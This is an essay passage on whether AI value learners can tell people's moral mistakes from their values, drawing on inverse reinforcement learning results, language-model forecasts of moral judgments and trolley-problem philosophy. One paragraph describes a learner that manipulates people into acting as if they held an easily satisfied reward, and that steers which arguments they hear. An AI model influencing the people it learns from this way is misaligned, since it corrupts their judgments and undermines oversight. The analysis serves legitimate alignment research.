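These findings are another reason not to use an assistant's own verdicts to forecast human ones. Chat fine-tuning rewards answers that people like to receive, which may differ from the answers people typically give. Asking the assistant to answer as a participant doesn't reliably solve the problem, since Dolan reports that the biases appeared with different kinds of prompts.

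Going back to the pretrained model isn't a general solution. It might avoid the exaggerated omission bias, but the pretrained models Raimondi and colleagues studied would have predicted almost no side-effect effect, which is one of the largest in moral psychology. Fine-tuning made those models more like people in this respect.

Training on human answers is a more direct approach. Centaur's developers trained it on about 10 million answers from 160 experiments and claimed it could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language" (quoted in Schröder and colleagues). Its results in Cheung and colleagues' fourth study are encouraging, because the training apparently didn't introduce the chat version's biases.

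The results are less encouraging in Schröder and colleagues' test with reworded scenarios, where Centaur closed only about 7% of the gap between Llama's average shift and people's (0.07 of 1.02 points). Even training on 10 million human answers seems to have done little to improve its responses to new moral contrasts.

Schröder and colleagues also summarise a critique of Centaur by Bowers and co-authors (2025), who argue that it had not faced difficult enough tests, that it can behave in ways no person would because it lacks the limits of human thinking, and that it is unclear how to get a psychological theory out of it. The last objection matters less to someone who only wants forecasts, but the first two matter a great deal, because a model that does well on familiar experiments may still fail on a new moral case.

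A model with no bias can still predict people inaccurately. If people choose inaction 10 points more often than their view of the outcomes explains, a forecast with no omission bias and a chat model with a 20-point bias are both off by 10 points. To find out whether Centaur is the better forecaster, researchers would have to compare its bias with people's on the same new dilemmas.

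## Can a value learner tell errors from values by observing judgments alone?

Even a model that predicted people's moral judgments perfectly, including every contrast between matched cases and every effect of wording, would not identify which judgments were mistakes. A value learner using it would therefore still have no way to determine what to aim at. In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolated this difficulty in what he called the easy goal inference problem. The problem assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. The problem is "easy" because it removes practical obstacles such as scarce data, but Christiano considered it wide open.

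A system that only had to imitate a person could look up her answers in a table of her judgments. To serve her better than her own judgments do, it must sometimes depart from the table, and it needs a model of her mistakes to know where. Predictive accuracy cannot identify the right model, because two models can reproduce the table exactly and still differ on what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could perfectly predict when this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

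When predictions are imperfect, the most accurate model can be wrong about a person's values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring tasks to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that identifies her goal but is slightly wrong about how the tasks lead to it could easily be less accurate.

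### Any values can fit any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what someone wants from what they do. Most assume that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a learner can infer without that assumption.

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. The planner *p* turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. If π is her complete behaviour, then

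π = *p*(*R*).

The learner sees only the policy π and has to work out the reward function *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every possible reward function is compatible with π, because any of them can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

They don't discuss trolleys, but their result applies if we treat giving a verdict as an action. A person might approve of diverting the trolley in the switch case but reject the push in the footbridge case. Each pair in this table reproduces those verdicts exactly.

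| Planner | Reward function | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what she does |
| Produces π and ignores the reward function | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | The opposite of everything she does |

More sensible explanations have a mirror image too. Reverse the sign of the reward function, and use a planner −*p* that reverses the sign back before it plans. The behaviour stays the same:

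(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

So if one explanation is that she wants to save lives and is fairly good at it, another is that she wants people to die and is fairly bad at it. Further observation can't show which is right, because π already covers every situation.

A learner that picked the wrong pair could do great harm. Its regret is the reward it misses by not following the best policy for the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the learner follows, some reward function would give it at least half of the largest possible regret.

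### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem when infinitely many curves pass through the same data points, and they usually choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't eliminate the pairs in the table, even though those pairs look contrived. They measure the complexity *K* of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

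A program for any compatible pair needs only one short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to produce the behaviour. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself:

*K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of the extra instruction. In the other direction, a short instruction such as "give 1 to whatever π does" turns a program for the behaviour into one of the contrived pairs. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long and each instruction takes 100 bits. A contrived pair then needs at most 1,000,100 bits, and no compatible pair can need fewer than 999,900. The contrived pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations available.

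A pair that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but don't prove it. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent one in which the reasonable pair is very short.

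The mirror image is a problem even if the reasonable pair is simple, because the two differ only by two minus signs. Those take very little code in any ordinary programming language, so the explanation that she wants people to die is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to save them.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the planner that ignores its reward function, because that planner runs about as fast as a program that simply produces the behaviour. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table. But a learner could still use one contrived pair for some situations and another for the rest, and there is no reason to think a reasonable pair would be simpler than this combination.

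### What a trapdoor can show

Nobody believes that people who divert trolleys secretly want more deaths. The trolley asymmetry is a more serious test because thoughtful people hold two different explanations of it:

- Explanation A: people value only lives, and an aversion to pushing distorts their judgment.
- Explanation B: people also value not using a person as a means, and their judgment is sound.

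Intervening saves a net four lives in both the switch and footbridge cases. Suppose each case therefore starts with a score of 4, and a person approves of intervening if the final score is positive. Under Explanation A, her planner subtracts 6 for pushing, while under Explanation B, her reward function subtracts 6 for using someone as a means. Both explanations give 4 for the switch and −2 for the push, so both predict that she will approve of the switch but not the push.

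A new case can distinguish the two explanations. If the bystander throws a switch that opens a trapdoor under the man, she uses him as a means without pushing him. Explanation A gives this case a score of 4, and Explanation B gives it −2. The experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman and by Bago and colleagues suggest that both pushing someone and using him as a means matter. If each subtracts 6, the scores are 4 for the switch, −2 for the trapdoor and −8 for the push.

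This helps explain the judgments, but each 6 could still come from either the reward function or the planner. The next table shows what a learner would do if it kept the aversions it treated as values and dropped those it treated as errors.

| Aversions treated as values | Trapdoor | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −2, refuse | −8, refuse |
| Using someone as a means | −2, refuse | −2, refuse |
| Pushing | 4, open it | −2, refuse |
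| Neither | 4, open it | 4, push |

All four rows predict the same human verdicts, because the person's total score is the same wherever the 6s come from. More cases could make the weights more precise or reveal a third feature, but they couldn't show whether a weight reflects something she values or an error in her judgment.

Evidence from inside a person's head might help, but it would also need interpreting. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls rather than folds. She might want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confident manner, that she will probably lose. If Alice were a computer program with clearly named variables, reading the code would settle the question, but a brain has no such labels. Even if a scan showed a strong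 emotion just before someone refused to push, that emotion could be either a distortion of the person's values or the way the person registers them.

### Can a learner discover the biases from data?

Researchers have tried to make the problem manageable by adding assumptions. Evans and colleagues built a model that infers preferences together with two possible sources of bad choices, false beliefs and temptation. They represented temptation by discounting an outcome *d* steps in the future to 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. If each step is a day and *k* = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person offered $100 now takes it. When the same choice is 30 days away, $100 on day 30 is worth $3.23 and $110 on day 31 is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110.

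In one test, a simulated diner ate at a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, although counting meals would favor the donut shop, because the diner's routes suggested that temptation might explain the donut meals. Of 50 people who saw the same routes, 54% also thought the diner preferred the café, but this sample is too small to distinguish 54% from an even split.

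The model could reach this conclusion because its designers had decided in advance that impatience was a bias. They could have put the discounting in the reward function instead and made the same predictions, but the model would then have described the diner as someone who values immediate pleasure. Evans and colleagues used people's inferences as the standard for judging their model, and call for alternatives.

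In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases without specifying them beforehand. They simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some were impatient, short-sighted, or wrong about their chances of slipping into a neighbouring square, and half of the 12 kinds chose their moves with some randomness. The researchers used a neural network as an adjustable planner and assumed that each agent planned the same way on all similar grids.

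That assumption alone doesn't exclude the mirror image, so they added another. In one method, the learner learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. In another, it had no known rewards, but its planner started out imitating an optimal agent, and it then adjusted the planner and rewards together. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn using the inferred rewards.

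| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is optimal apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no optimal start | 2.6% |

The last method earned almost no reward, yet it was the best at predicting what the optimal agent would do on new grids. It predicted 72.4% of the agent's actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the same method with an optimal start. Accuracy is a rough measure here because several actions are often equally good. Even so, the method predicted behaviour better while almost completely failing to identify the goal behind it.

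Learning the planner also lost some reward, because the neural network planned imperfectly. For the optimal agent, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the learned planners earned between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their averages over all 12 agents are less discouraging, since the exact planner earned only 71.9%, partly because it failed badly on some of the noisy agents.

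The assumptions that made these methods work are hard to transfer to moral judgment. Using tasks with known rewards would require moral cases where we already know what people value, which is what the learner is trying to find out. Assuming that people are nearly optimal is easier, but it favours Explanation B over Explanation A, because B treats the refusal to push as sound. A learner that assumes this would tend to classify a stable, widespread departure as a value unless there were strong evidence against doing so. Shah and colleagues also warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

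People's moral judgments may improve with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied observers who infer the preferences of someone still learning to act well. They proved that reliable inference is possible in some settings and impossible in others. In their models, the person either comes to do about as well as a good strategy would have done or settles into mostly choosing the best actions. Applying this to moral judgment would mean assuming that people's later verdicts are better than their earlier ones, which a record of the verdicts can't establish.

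### How much damage does a slightly wrong model of error do?

Any realistic model of human error will be at least slightly wrong. Steinhardt and Evans describe a writer who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and starts on the last possible day. After six days of watching her relax, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from noise becomes very confident that she doesn't care about the paper, while a learner that allows for procrastination never does. Both observe the same behaviour, so the difference comes entirely from their assumptions about her errors.

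Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general relationship between error in the model of a person and error in the inferred reward. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, they showed that in the worst case a person can behave almost exactly as the learner assumes, yet the squared error in the inferred reward function exceeds half of its largest possible value. To construct such a person, they had to place the departures from the learner's model on exactly the actions that the learner observed.

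Under a further condition, they proved a reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*,

where *D* measures how far the person's behaviour is from the model and *c* is a positive constant that depends on how sharply the behaviour identifies the reward. Halving *D* then halves the bound. Roughly, the condition is that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive again. It sounds natural, though the researchers found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

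The researchers also had 10 people play a game of landing a spacecraft, and the learner had to infer the landing pad's location from their play. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so assuming that they were skilled gave the wrong location. The inferred location became more accurate as the learner's model came closer to how people really played. The researchers could check the inferred location because they knew where the pad was, but they couldn't check a value inferred from moral judgments in this way.

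If a learner models a person's bias correctly, biased behaviour can tell it more about her values than perfectly rational behaviour would. Chan, Critch and Dragan give an example in *Human irrationality* (2021) with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which she prefers. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

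Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic. They point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best. In most real cases several fit equally well, even if the learner's model of how people choose is correct. They also object to measuring errors by the numerical distance between two reward functions, because two functions can be numerically close and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders. Their own measure compares the rankings, and is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they are opposite.

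By Skalse and Abate's measure, very small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the learner's conclusion. Suppose a person approves of an act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*)), where *U* is how strongly she favours it. She approves 50.25% of the time if *U* is 0.01 and 49.75% of the time if it is −0.01, so an error of half a percentage point would reverse the inferred preference. The reversal might matter little here, because she barely cares, but the measure still counts it as complete.

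They also show that the usual models can produce large errors if the learner is even slightly wrong about how a person discounts the future or how actions lead to outcomes. Being wrong about how noisy the person's choices are does not cause such large errors. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that a learner that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error in its model, while one that assumes noisy choices tolerates many kinds. These are all worst-case results, so they show what a learner can't rule out, not what usually happens.

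A learner that misjudges a person's beliefs can also misjudge her values or biases, as the footbridge case shows. Suppose she cares only about saving lives but doubts that the man's body would stop the trolley. If she puts the chance at *q*, pushing saves 5*q* − 1 lives on average, so she should refuse whenever *q* is below 20%. If her estimate is 19% but the learner thinks it is 21%, the learner must explain her refusal by a value or a bias that she doesn't have.

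### Can people say which of their judgments are mistakes?

People often call their own choices mistakes. The smoker in Evans and colleagues' example, for instance, regrets smoking. People also judge each other's rationality, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share normative assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they didn't learn from observation. A value learner could use these assumptions instead of inventing its own.

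If the learner assumes that people are mostly sincere and have some idea of what they want, it can reject the most absurd explanations, such as that rescuers are hoping for more deaths. But that assumption has to come from outside the data. A statement such as "I was wrong to refuse" is also behaviour, so a complete record already contains it, and the contrived planners reproduce it along with everything else. Somebody has to decide that such statements are evidence about the reward function.

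The learner would then have to deal with disagreement about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, in which many people's choices between gambles violate a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one side. Ideas about rationality also vary between cultures, and people are partly blind to their own biases. The order of the questions can change how someone assesses her own values, so framing can also affect the procedure for identifying framing departures.

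Self-correction works better for some departures than for others. If a person gives opposite answers to two descriptions of the same disease programme, she may well agree that one is wrong when shown both and asked to reconsider, though she might need help deciding which. In the footbridge case, one person might say on reflection that she was merely squeamish about pushing the man, while another might say that she had no right to use him. The first verdict would support Explanation A and the second Explanation B, so the learner would have reproduced the philosophical disagreement without resolving it.

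The answers may also depend on which principles people can put into words. In the 2006 study by Cushman, Young and Hauser, participants generally cited the principle about contact but not the principle about means. A learner that counted only the reasons people could state would keep the aversion to contact and discard the aversion to using someone as a means. That would be a problem for Explanation B and for the many philosophers who find the distinction between means and side effects much easier to defend than the distinction based on contact.

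A learner that can influence people can also affect the corrections it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a learner gives even a small probability to a very easily satisfied reward function, it may gain by pushing people to behave as if they had that reward function. A system that asks for second thoughts could do something similar by choosing which arguments to present and when to stop asking. To prevent this, its designers would have to specify which influences on a person's judgment are legitimate, and they can't learn that from her judgments alone either.

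## Are the departures mistakes or moral evidence?

If a record of people's judgments can't show which of them are mistakes, we need other reasons for calling one a mistake. Some philosophers examine the process that produced a judgment and argue that we shouldn't trust it in that case. Others treat firm judgments about cases as evidence, and think we should revise or reject a theory that conflicts with enough of them.

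### Good rules in unusual cases

In a 2005 article on moral heuristics, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that many firm moral convictions are rules of thumb that work in ordinary cases but fail in unusual ones. He took the idea from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's research on factual judgment. Most people guess that more words in a novel end in "ing" than have "n" as their second-to-last letter. They must be wrong, because every word that ends in "ing" has "n" as its second-to-last letter. They judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind, which usually works.

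Nobody can prove a moral error this way. Sunstein therefore looked for cases in which people would admit the error whatever theory they held, or would have to accept only what he called weak consequentialism to admit it. Weak consequentialism is the view that, other things being equal, consequences matter in deciding what the law should be. A weak consequentialist needn't be a utilitarian and can count rights violations as bad consequences.

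One of his examples comes from experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, in which people chose between two equally priced cars. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill them. More than two-thirds of participants chose the first car, although its drivers were about twice as likely to die. People who had a plain choice between 2% and 1.01% took the smaller risk, so the result wasn't due to confusion about the numbers. Sunstein argues that participants were applying a sound rule about people, that one should punish betrayals of trust, to a device that can't betray anyone.

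Koehler and Gershoff replied that the preference may be reasonable, because a fatal airbag also destroys the family's trust in car makers and safety agencies and makes the world feel less safe. Sunstein answered that airbag deaths do this extra damage only because people are averse to betrayal, so the damage can't justify the aversion. He also doubted that drivers would double their own risk of death to spare other people's feelings. His first answer is weak, because distress is a real harm even if a different attitude would have prevented it. The second is more convincing, because the drivers presumably wanted to survive and so chose badly by their own standard.

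Sunstein's example of emissions trading is less persuasive. Emissions trading lets companies buy and sell permits to pollute, which can cut pollution at the lowest cost. The philosopher Michael Sandel objected that this removes the stigma that polluting deserves. Sunstein thinks Sandel was overextending the rule that nobody may do wrong for a fee. The rule suits assault, which should never happen, but some pollution comes from cars and power stations that people have good reason to want.

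Someone could agree with all of that and still think that each company owes its neighbours some effort of its own. Paul Weirich, one of the article's commentators, compared this attitude to preferring a no-parking zone outside a hospital to a high parking fee. Sunstein's argument against Sandel is about when pollution is wrong, and calling Sandel's view a heuristic adds nothing to that argument.

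Other commentators made a similar complaint about the whole method. Matthew Adler pointed out that weak consequentialism has two readings. If consequences decide only when nothing else does, someone who cares first about desert, or about not actively causing harm, makes no mistake in Sunstein's examples. If consequences can outweigh such concerns, the examples do show mistakes, but only by a standard that many ethicists reject. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, a utilitarian, thought Sunstein should have defended a controversial standard openly, because a standard based on people's intuitions is of little use for criticising those intuitions.

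Sunstein replied that every theory can have its own heuristics. A Kantian who thinks lying is wrong for some deeper reason may find that the rule "never lie" sometimes fails to serve that reason. He also expected most people to agree, on reflection, that many of their intuitions had misfired. But Jonathan Haidt had interviewed several hundred people about taboo violations such as safe, consensual sex between adult siblings, and had never heard anyone concede that their gut feeling was a mistake.

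David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann proposed that a judgment is an error only if the person who made it would reject what influenced it. They described a study of managers who judged an employee for failing to post a package on time. Liberal and conservative managers were both harsher when the delay had severe consequences. When the researchers asked them to imagine that the consequences had been mild, liberals reduced the punishment, while conservatives thought it right to punish according to the outcome. By this definition, the harsher judgment was a mistake for the liberals but not for the conservatives. Sunstein objected that people who stubbornly refuse to reconsider would never count as wrong.

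Sunstein hardly argues for his view of the trolley cases. He sets the philosophical literature aside and asserts that the switch and footbridge cases do not differ in principle, and that they seem different because of a useful rule against throwing people to their deaths. His general case against exotic examples is stronger. In real life, people who believe they must kill someone to save others are often mistaken or self-serving, so a firm rule against doing it probably prevents more harm than it causes. In the footbridge case, the push is certain to work, so this reason for the rule does not apply, but people still feel that pushing is wrong.

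John Mikhail replied that scientists learn a great deal from artificial materials, such as the nonsense sentences linguists use. They do, but they learn how the mind works. A linguist who has described a community's shared sense of grammar doesn't have to ask whether the community is right.

### The argument from personal force

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief lacks justification by explaining how people come to hold it. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, made such an argument about the footbridge case in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), using Joshua Greene's early brain-imaging research. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, than "impersonal" ones, such as the switch case. Greene proposed that people have a strong negative reaction to the thought of pushing someone to his death,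 but no such reaction to throwing a switch, so in the switch case they fall back on the obvious principle of minimising harm.

Singer added an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could harm each other only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling. So they developed immediate emotional responses to that kind of violence, but not to killing someone by throwing a switch. If that is why we judge the two cases differently, he asks, why should we expect anything to justify the difference?

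Greene later argued that the important feature was personal force, the force of the agent's own muscles. With that refinement, the argument runs:

1. People judge pushing the man to be worse than diverting the trolley because pushing uses personal force.
2. Whether an agent uses personal force makes no moral difference.
3. A difference in judgment that depends on a morally irrelevant feature is not evidence of a moral difference.
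4. So people's harsher judgment of the push is not evidence that pushing is worse.

Premise 2 is plausible, since hardly any ethicists think that using one's muscles matters in itself. Premise 1 is only half true, because personal force accounted for about half of the gap in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study of academics. If the argument works, it discredits that half, but people would still have rated the sacrifice as worse when it used someone as a means.

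Singer anticipates this reply and answers it with the loop case, where most people accept diverting the trolley even though the man's body has to stop it. This is awkward for philosophers who trust intuitions about cases and think using someone as a means explains the footbridge case. But Singer doesn't think intuitions about cases can establish moral principles, so he can use the loop case only to show that his opponents' intuitions are inconsistent, not that using people as means is harmless.

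The conclusion is also weaker than a utilitarian needs, because it removes one objection to pushing the man without giving any reason to push him. Someone who becomes convinced that the two cases don't differ might decide that diverting the trolley is wrong too.

### What does the neuroscience contribute?

Singer acknowledged that Greene's data could not prove any ethical view right or wrong without a further normative argument. The philosopher Selim Berker thought that any such conclusion depended entirely on this further argument, not on the data. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), he posed this as a dilemma for anyone who uses such research to discredit judgments like the refusal to push.

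The critic cannot tell whether the refusal is reliable from the fact that it comes from emotion or that evolution produced it. Fear is an emotion that evolved, and it is often an accurate sign of danger. To show that an emotional response misleads us about morality, the critic would have to know what the right answers are.

If the critic argues from premises 1 to 4 instead, the argument depends on the claim that personal force is morally irrelevant, which no brain scan can support. Premise 1 doesn't need the scans either, because comparing people's answers to a push and a trapdoor shows what they respond to. The argument would therefore be just as strong if every scan were faulty. Berker added that to compare the judgments fairly, we must also check whether those in favour of the push ignore something relevant, such as whether the man has agreed to die.

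Berker also questioned some of the evidence. Greene had predicted that people who approved of personal sacrifices would take longer to answer, because they had to overcome an emotional reaction, and Singer reported that the data confirmed this. But the analysis averaged response times over different dilemmas. If 100 people all reject the sacrifice in an easy dilemma after 4 seconds, and in a hard one 50 approve and 50 reject, all after 7 seconds, then approvals average 7 seconds and rejections 5. Yet approving and rejecting took equally long in the only dilemma where people did both. Greene and colleagues later reported that a distracting task interfered selectively with utilitarian judgments, which is better evidence for the psychological theory but doesn't affect Berker's dilemma.

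In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), Guy Kahane objects to Singer's appeal to evolution. Such an argument needs one premise about what caused a belief and another that this cause doesn't track moral truth. If natural selection doesn't track moral truth, every moral belief it has shaped is in doubt. These surely include the belief that pain is bad, since animals that didn't mind injury left few descendants, and utilitarians depend on that belief as much as anyone.

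Singer had tried to protect utilitarianism by suggesting that some of its principles come from reason, including the judgment that five deaths are a greater tragedy than one. He compared this judgment to the self-evident axioms of the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Evolution favours concern for relatives and allies, so perhaps it didn't give us the idea that everyone's good counts equally. But a utilitarian also needs a view about what is good for each person, and that view is still open to evolutionary debunking. Kahane concluded that such debunking, if it works at all, would force a far more radical revision of our values than its advocates intend.

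Kahane's objection doesn't apply to premises 1 to 4, which don't mention evolution. The debunker can therefore avoid it by relying on the claim that personal force is morally irrelevant, but must then accept Berker's point that the argument needs a moral premise that science can't supply.

Greene accepts that he needs such a premise. He circulated a first reply, *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), which he described as work in progress. His fuller answer, *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), describes two ways science can matter to ethics.

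The first is direct. Nearly everyone agrees that a defendant's race is irrelevant to guilt, but it takes research to find out whether juries respond to it. When the research shows that they do, we learn that some verdicts are unjustified, which we couldn't have learned from the moral premise alone. Experiments on personal force are supposed to work the same way. This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks psychology has no place in ethics, but the research behind it compares people's answers to different stories, so it doesn't show that the brain scans matter. Königs (2018) also considers it unclear whether Greene's case for utilitarianism needs the neuroscience, though he notes that Greene has revised the argument several times.

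The indirect way relies on a comparison between moral judgment and a camera. A camera's automatic settings are quick and work well for ordinary pictures, while manual mode is slower but can cope with unusual conditions. Greene thinks moral emotions resemble the automatic settings. They can be reliable about problems that evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared us for. He thinks it would take a "cognitive miracle" for them to be reliable about a problem that none of the three has prepared us for, so we should rely more on deliberate reasoning in those cases.

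The advice to reason deliberately about unfamiliar cases is sensible, but it doesn't by itself support utilitarianism, because Kleingeld's Kantian treatment of the loop case is also deliberate reasoning. It's hard to say whether the footbridge case is unfamiliar. Using a person to stop a trolley is unfamiliar, but everyone has experience of people who are willing to hurt others for what they consider a good cause.

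### When a judgment can overturn a theory

Philosophers have long used cases as evidence against utilitarianism. In 1957 H. J. McCloskey imagined a sheriff who could prevent a mob from lynching half a dozen innocent people by framing one innocent man. McCloskey argued that if utilitarianism is true, the sheriff might have to frame him. But framing him would be wrong, so utilitarianism is false. The argument is valid, and a utilitarian has to deny that framing the man would be wrong.

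John Rawls turned this kind of argument into a method, which he called reflective equilibrium. It starts from considered judgments, which are the ones people make confidently, when they are not upset or frightened and don't stand to gain from the answer. One then looks for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, one revises whichever seems less credible after reflection. A firm judgment, such as the conviction that slavery is unjust, can overturn an attractive principle, but Rawls thought that no judgment was immune to revision.

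Singer objects that Rawls treats moral judgments like scientific data. A theory in physics has to explain the measurements, or at least account for the errors in them, but an ethical theory is about what we ought to do and need not explain why we think as we do. Our judgments may have only a historical explanation. People's views on suicide and euthanasia, for instance, may come from centuries of Christian teaching, even if they no longer accept its authority. In Singer's view, the correct theory might contradict all of our ordinary moral judgments.

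Norman Daniels answered by widening reflective equilibrium to include theories about psychology, society and the nature of persons. An explanation like Singer's can then count against a judgment, and a metaphysical theory can also affect the outcome. For example, many people reject utilitarianism because it balances one person's loss against another's gain, as though they were parts of a single life. Derek Parfit argued that the boundaries between persons matter less than we suppose. If he is right, that objection is weaker, whatever our intuitions about particular cases.

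Singer does not object to the wide version, but says that it no longer rules anything out. Even a system built entirely from one supposedly certain principle could count as a reflective equilibrium. Still, the method requires anyone who rejects a judgment to have a reason she finds more credible than that judgment. Singer's argument meets this requirement by relying on the claim that personal force is irrelevant. That claim is also a considered moral judgment, though more general than a verdict on the footbridge case.

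Frances Kamm gives judgments about cases more authority than almost anyone else does. She makes small changes to a story, notes how her verdict changes, and looks for a principle that fits all the verdicts. The principle must also express something worth caring about. One of her principles is, roughly, that a harm may result from saving the greater number but may not be the means of saving them. In the switch case, moving the trolley away from the five saves them and also kills the one. In the footbridge case, the five are saved only if the trolley hits the man, so the harm to him is the means of saving them.

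Kamm tests such principles with cases that separate features that usually occur together. In one, the five are sitting on a giant turntable. Pushing it swings them out of the trolley's path but crushes a bystander. She considers this permissible, though the agent kills someone with a push. Berker used the case to show that the distinction between harming someone up close and harming someone from a distance is not the one deontologists draw.

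There is reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. Sunstein thought that philosophers who invent exotic cases find situations where normally sound intuitions go wrong, and then build theories on the errors. Kamm's second step gives some protection, because a principle that only fitted a series of errors would be unlikely to express a plausible value. It gives less protection against bias in choosing which values seem plausible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which cases are presented affects ethicists' judgments as well as other people's. This is also a problem for Kamm's method, especially where a principle depends on a slight difference between two elaborate cases.

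Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on the trolley cases shows that when a principle and a judgment conflict, either one can be revised. In 1985 she used her judgment about the loop case to reject the proposed principle that what matters is whether the agent uses someone as a means. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), a principle led her to give up her earlier judgment about the switch case. She imagined a bystander who could do nothing, turn the trolley onto one workman, or turn it onto himself. She argued that if he won't turn it onto himself, he may not turn it onto the workman. She compared doing so to giving to charity with someone else's money.

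Thomson then removed the third option, so the bystander could no longer sacrifice himself. She argued that if he wouldn't have sacrificed himself given the chance, his inability to do it gives him no more right to sacrifice the workman. Since morality doesn't require him to give his life for five strangers, she concluded that he must leave the trolley alone.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what the bystander would do to what he may do. A bystander who would have turned the trolley onto himself seems to escape the argument, but it would be odd if only heroes were permitted to throw the switch. Yet Thomson offered her own debunking explanation for the popular verdict. She suggested that turning a trolley is so undramatic that people overlook what it does to the man on the other track, so killing him seems less bad than it is. Greene and Singer think instead that the vividness of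 the push makes killing seem worse than it is. Both explanations fit the same difference in people's judgments, so the difference can't show which is correct.

### Intuition as a learned skill

Other writers trust moral intuitions more than the critics discussed so far, who assume that an intuition is either an inherited reflex or a crude rule. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* contrasts Singer with James Woodward and John Allman, who in 2007 defended emotional intuitions as shortcuts that need not mislead us. Peter Railton gave a detailed account of this kind in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), arguing that emotion is part of a flexible learning system that builds expectations about people and situations and adjusts them when they prove wrong. For example, an experienced person may sense that something is wrong with a plan long before she can say what.

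Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, compares moral learning to learning a language. Children are taught little grammar explicitly, but they hear a lot of speech, form expectations about it and pay attention when something surprises them. They learn about people in a similar way. By nine months they can work out what someone is trying to do, and by 12 to 16 months they can relate means to goals. Three- and four-year-olds will question an authority's rule if they think it is unfair or causes inappropriate harm. Railton takes this to suggest that ordinary ethical intuitions may come from general learning abilities, which pick up morally relevant features from experience without anyone having to list them.

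In his 2014 article, Railton applied the idea to trolley cases, using informal polls of his students. In one case, the only way to stop the trolley is to beckon to a man so that he steps onto the track. The students tended to reject this, as they did the push, although the agent touches no one. They were more willing to accept a case in which the agent waves five people off the track and their movement knocks someone else into danger. Railton suggested that people were imagining what sort of person could do such a thing and considering whether they would trust him. Classroom polls are weak evidence, but these count against the claim that personal force alone explains the refusal to push.

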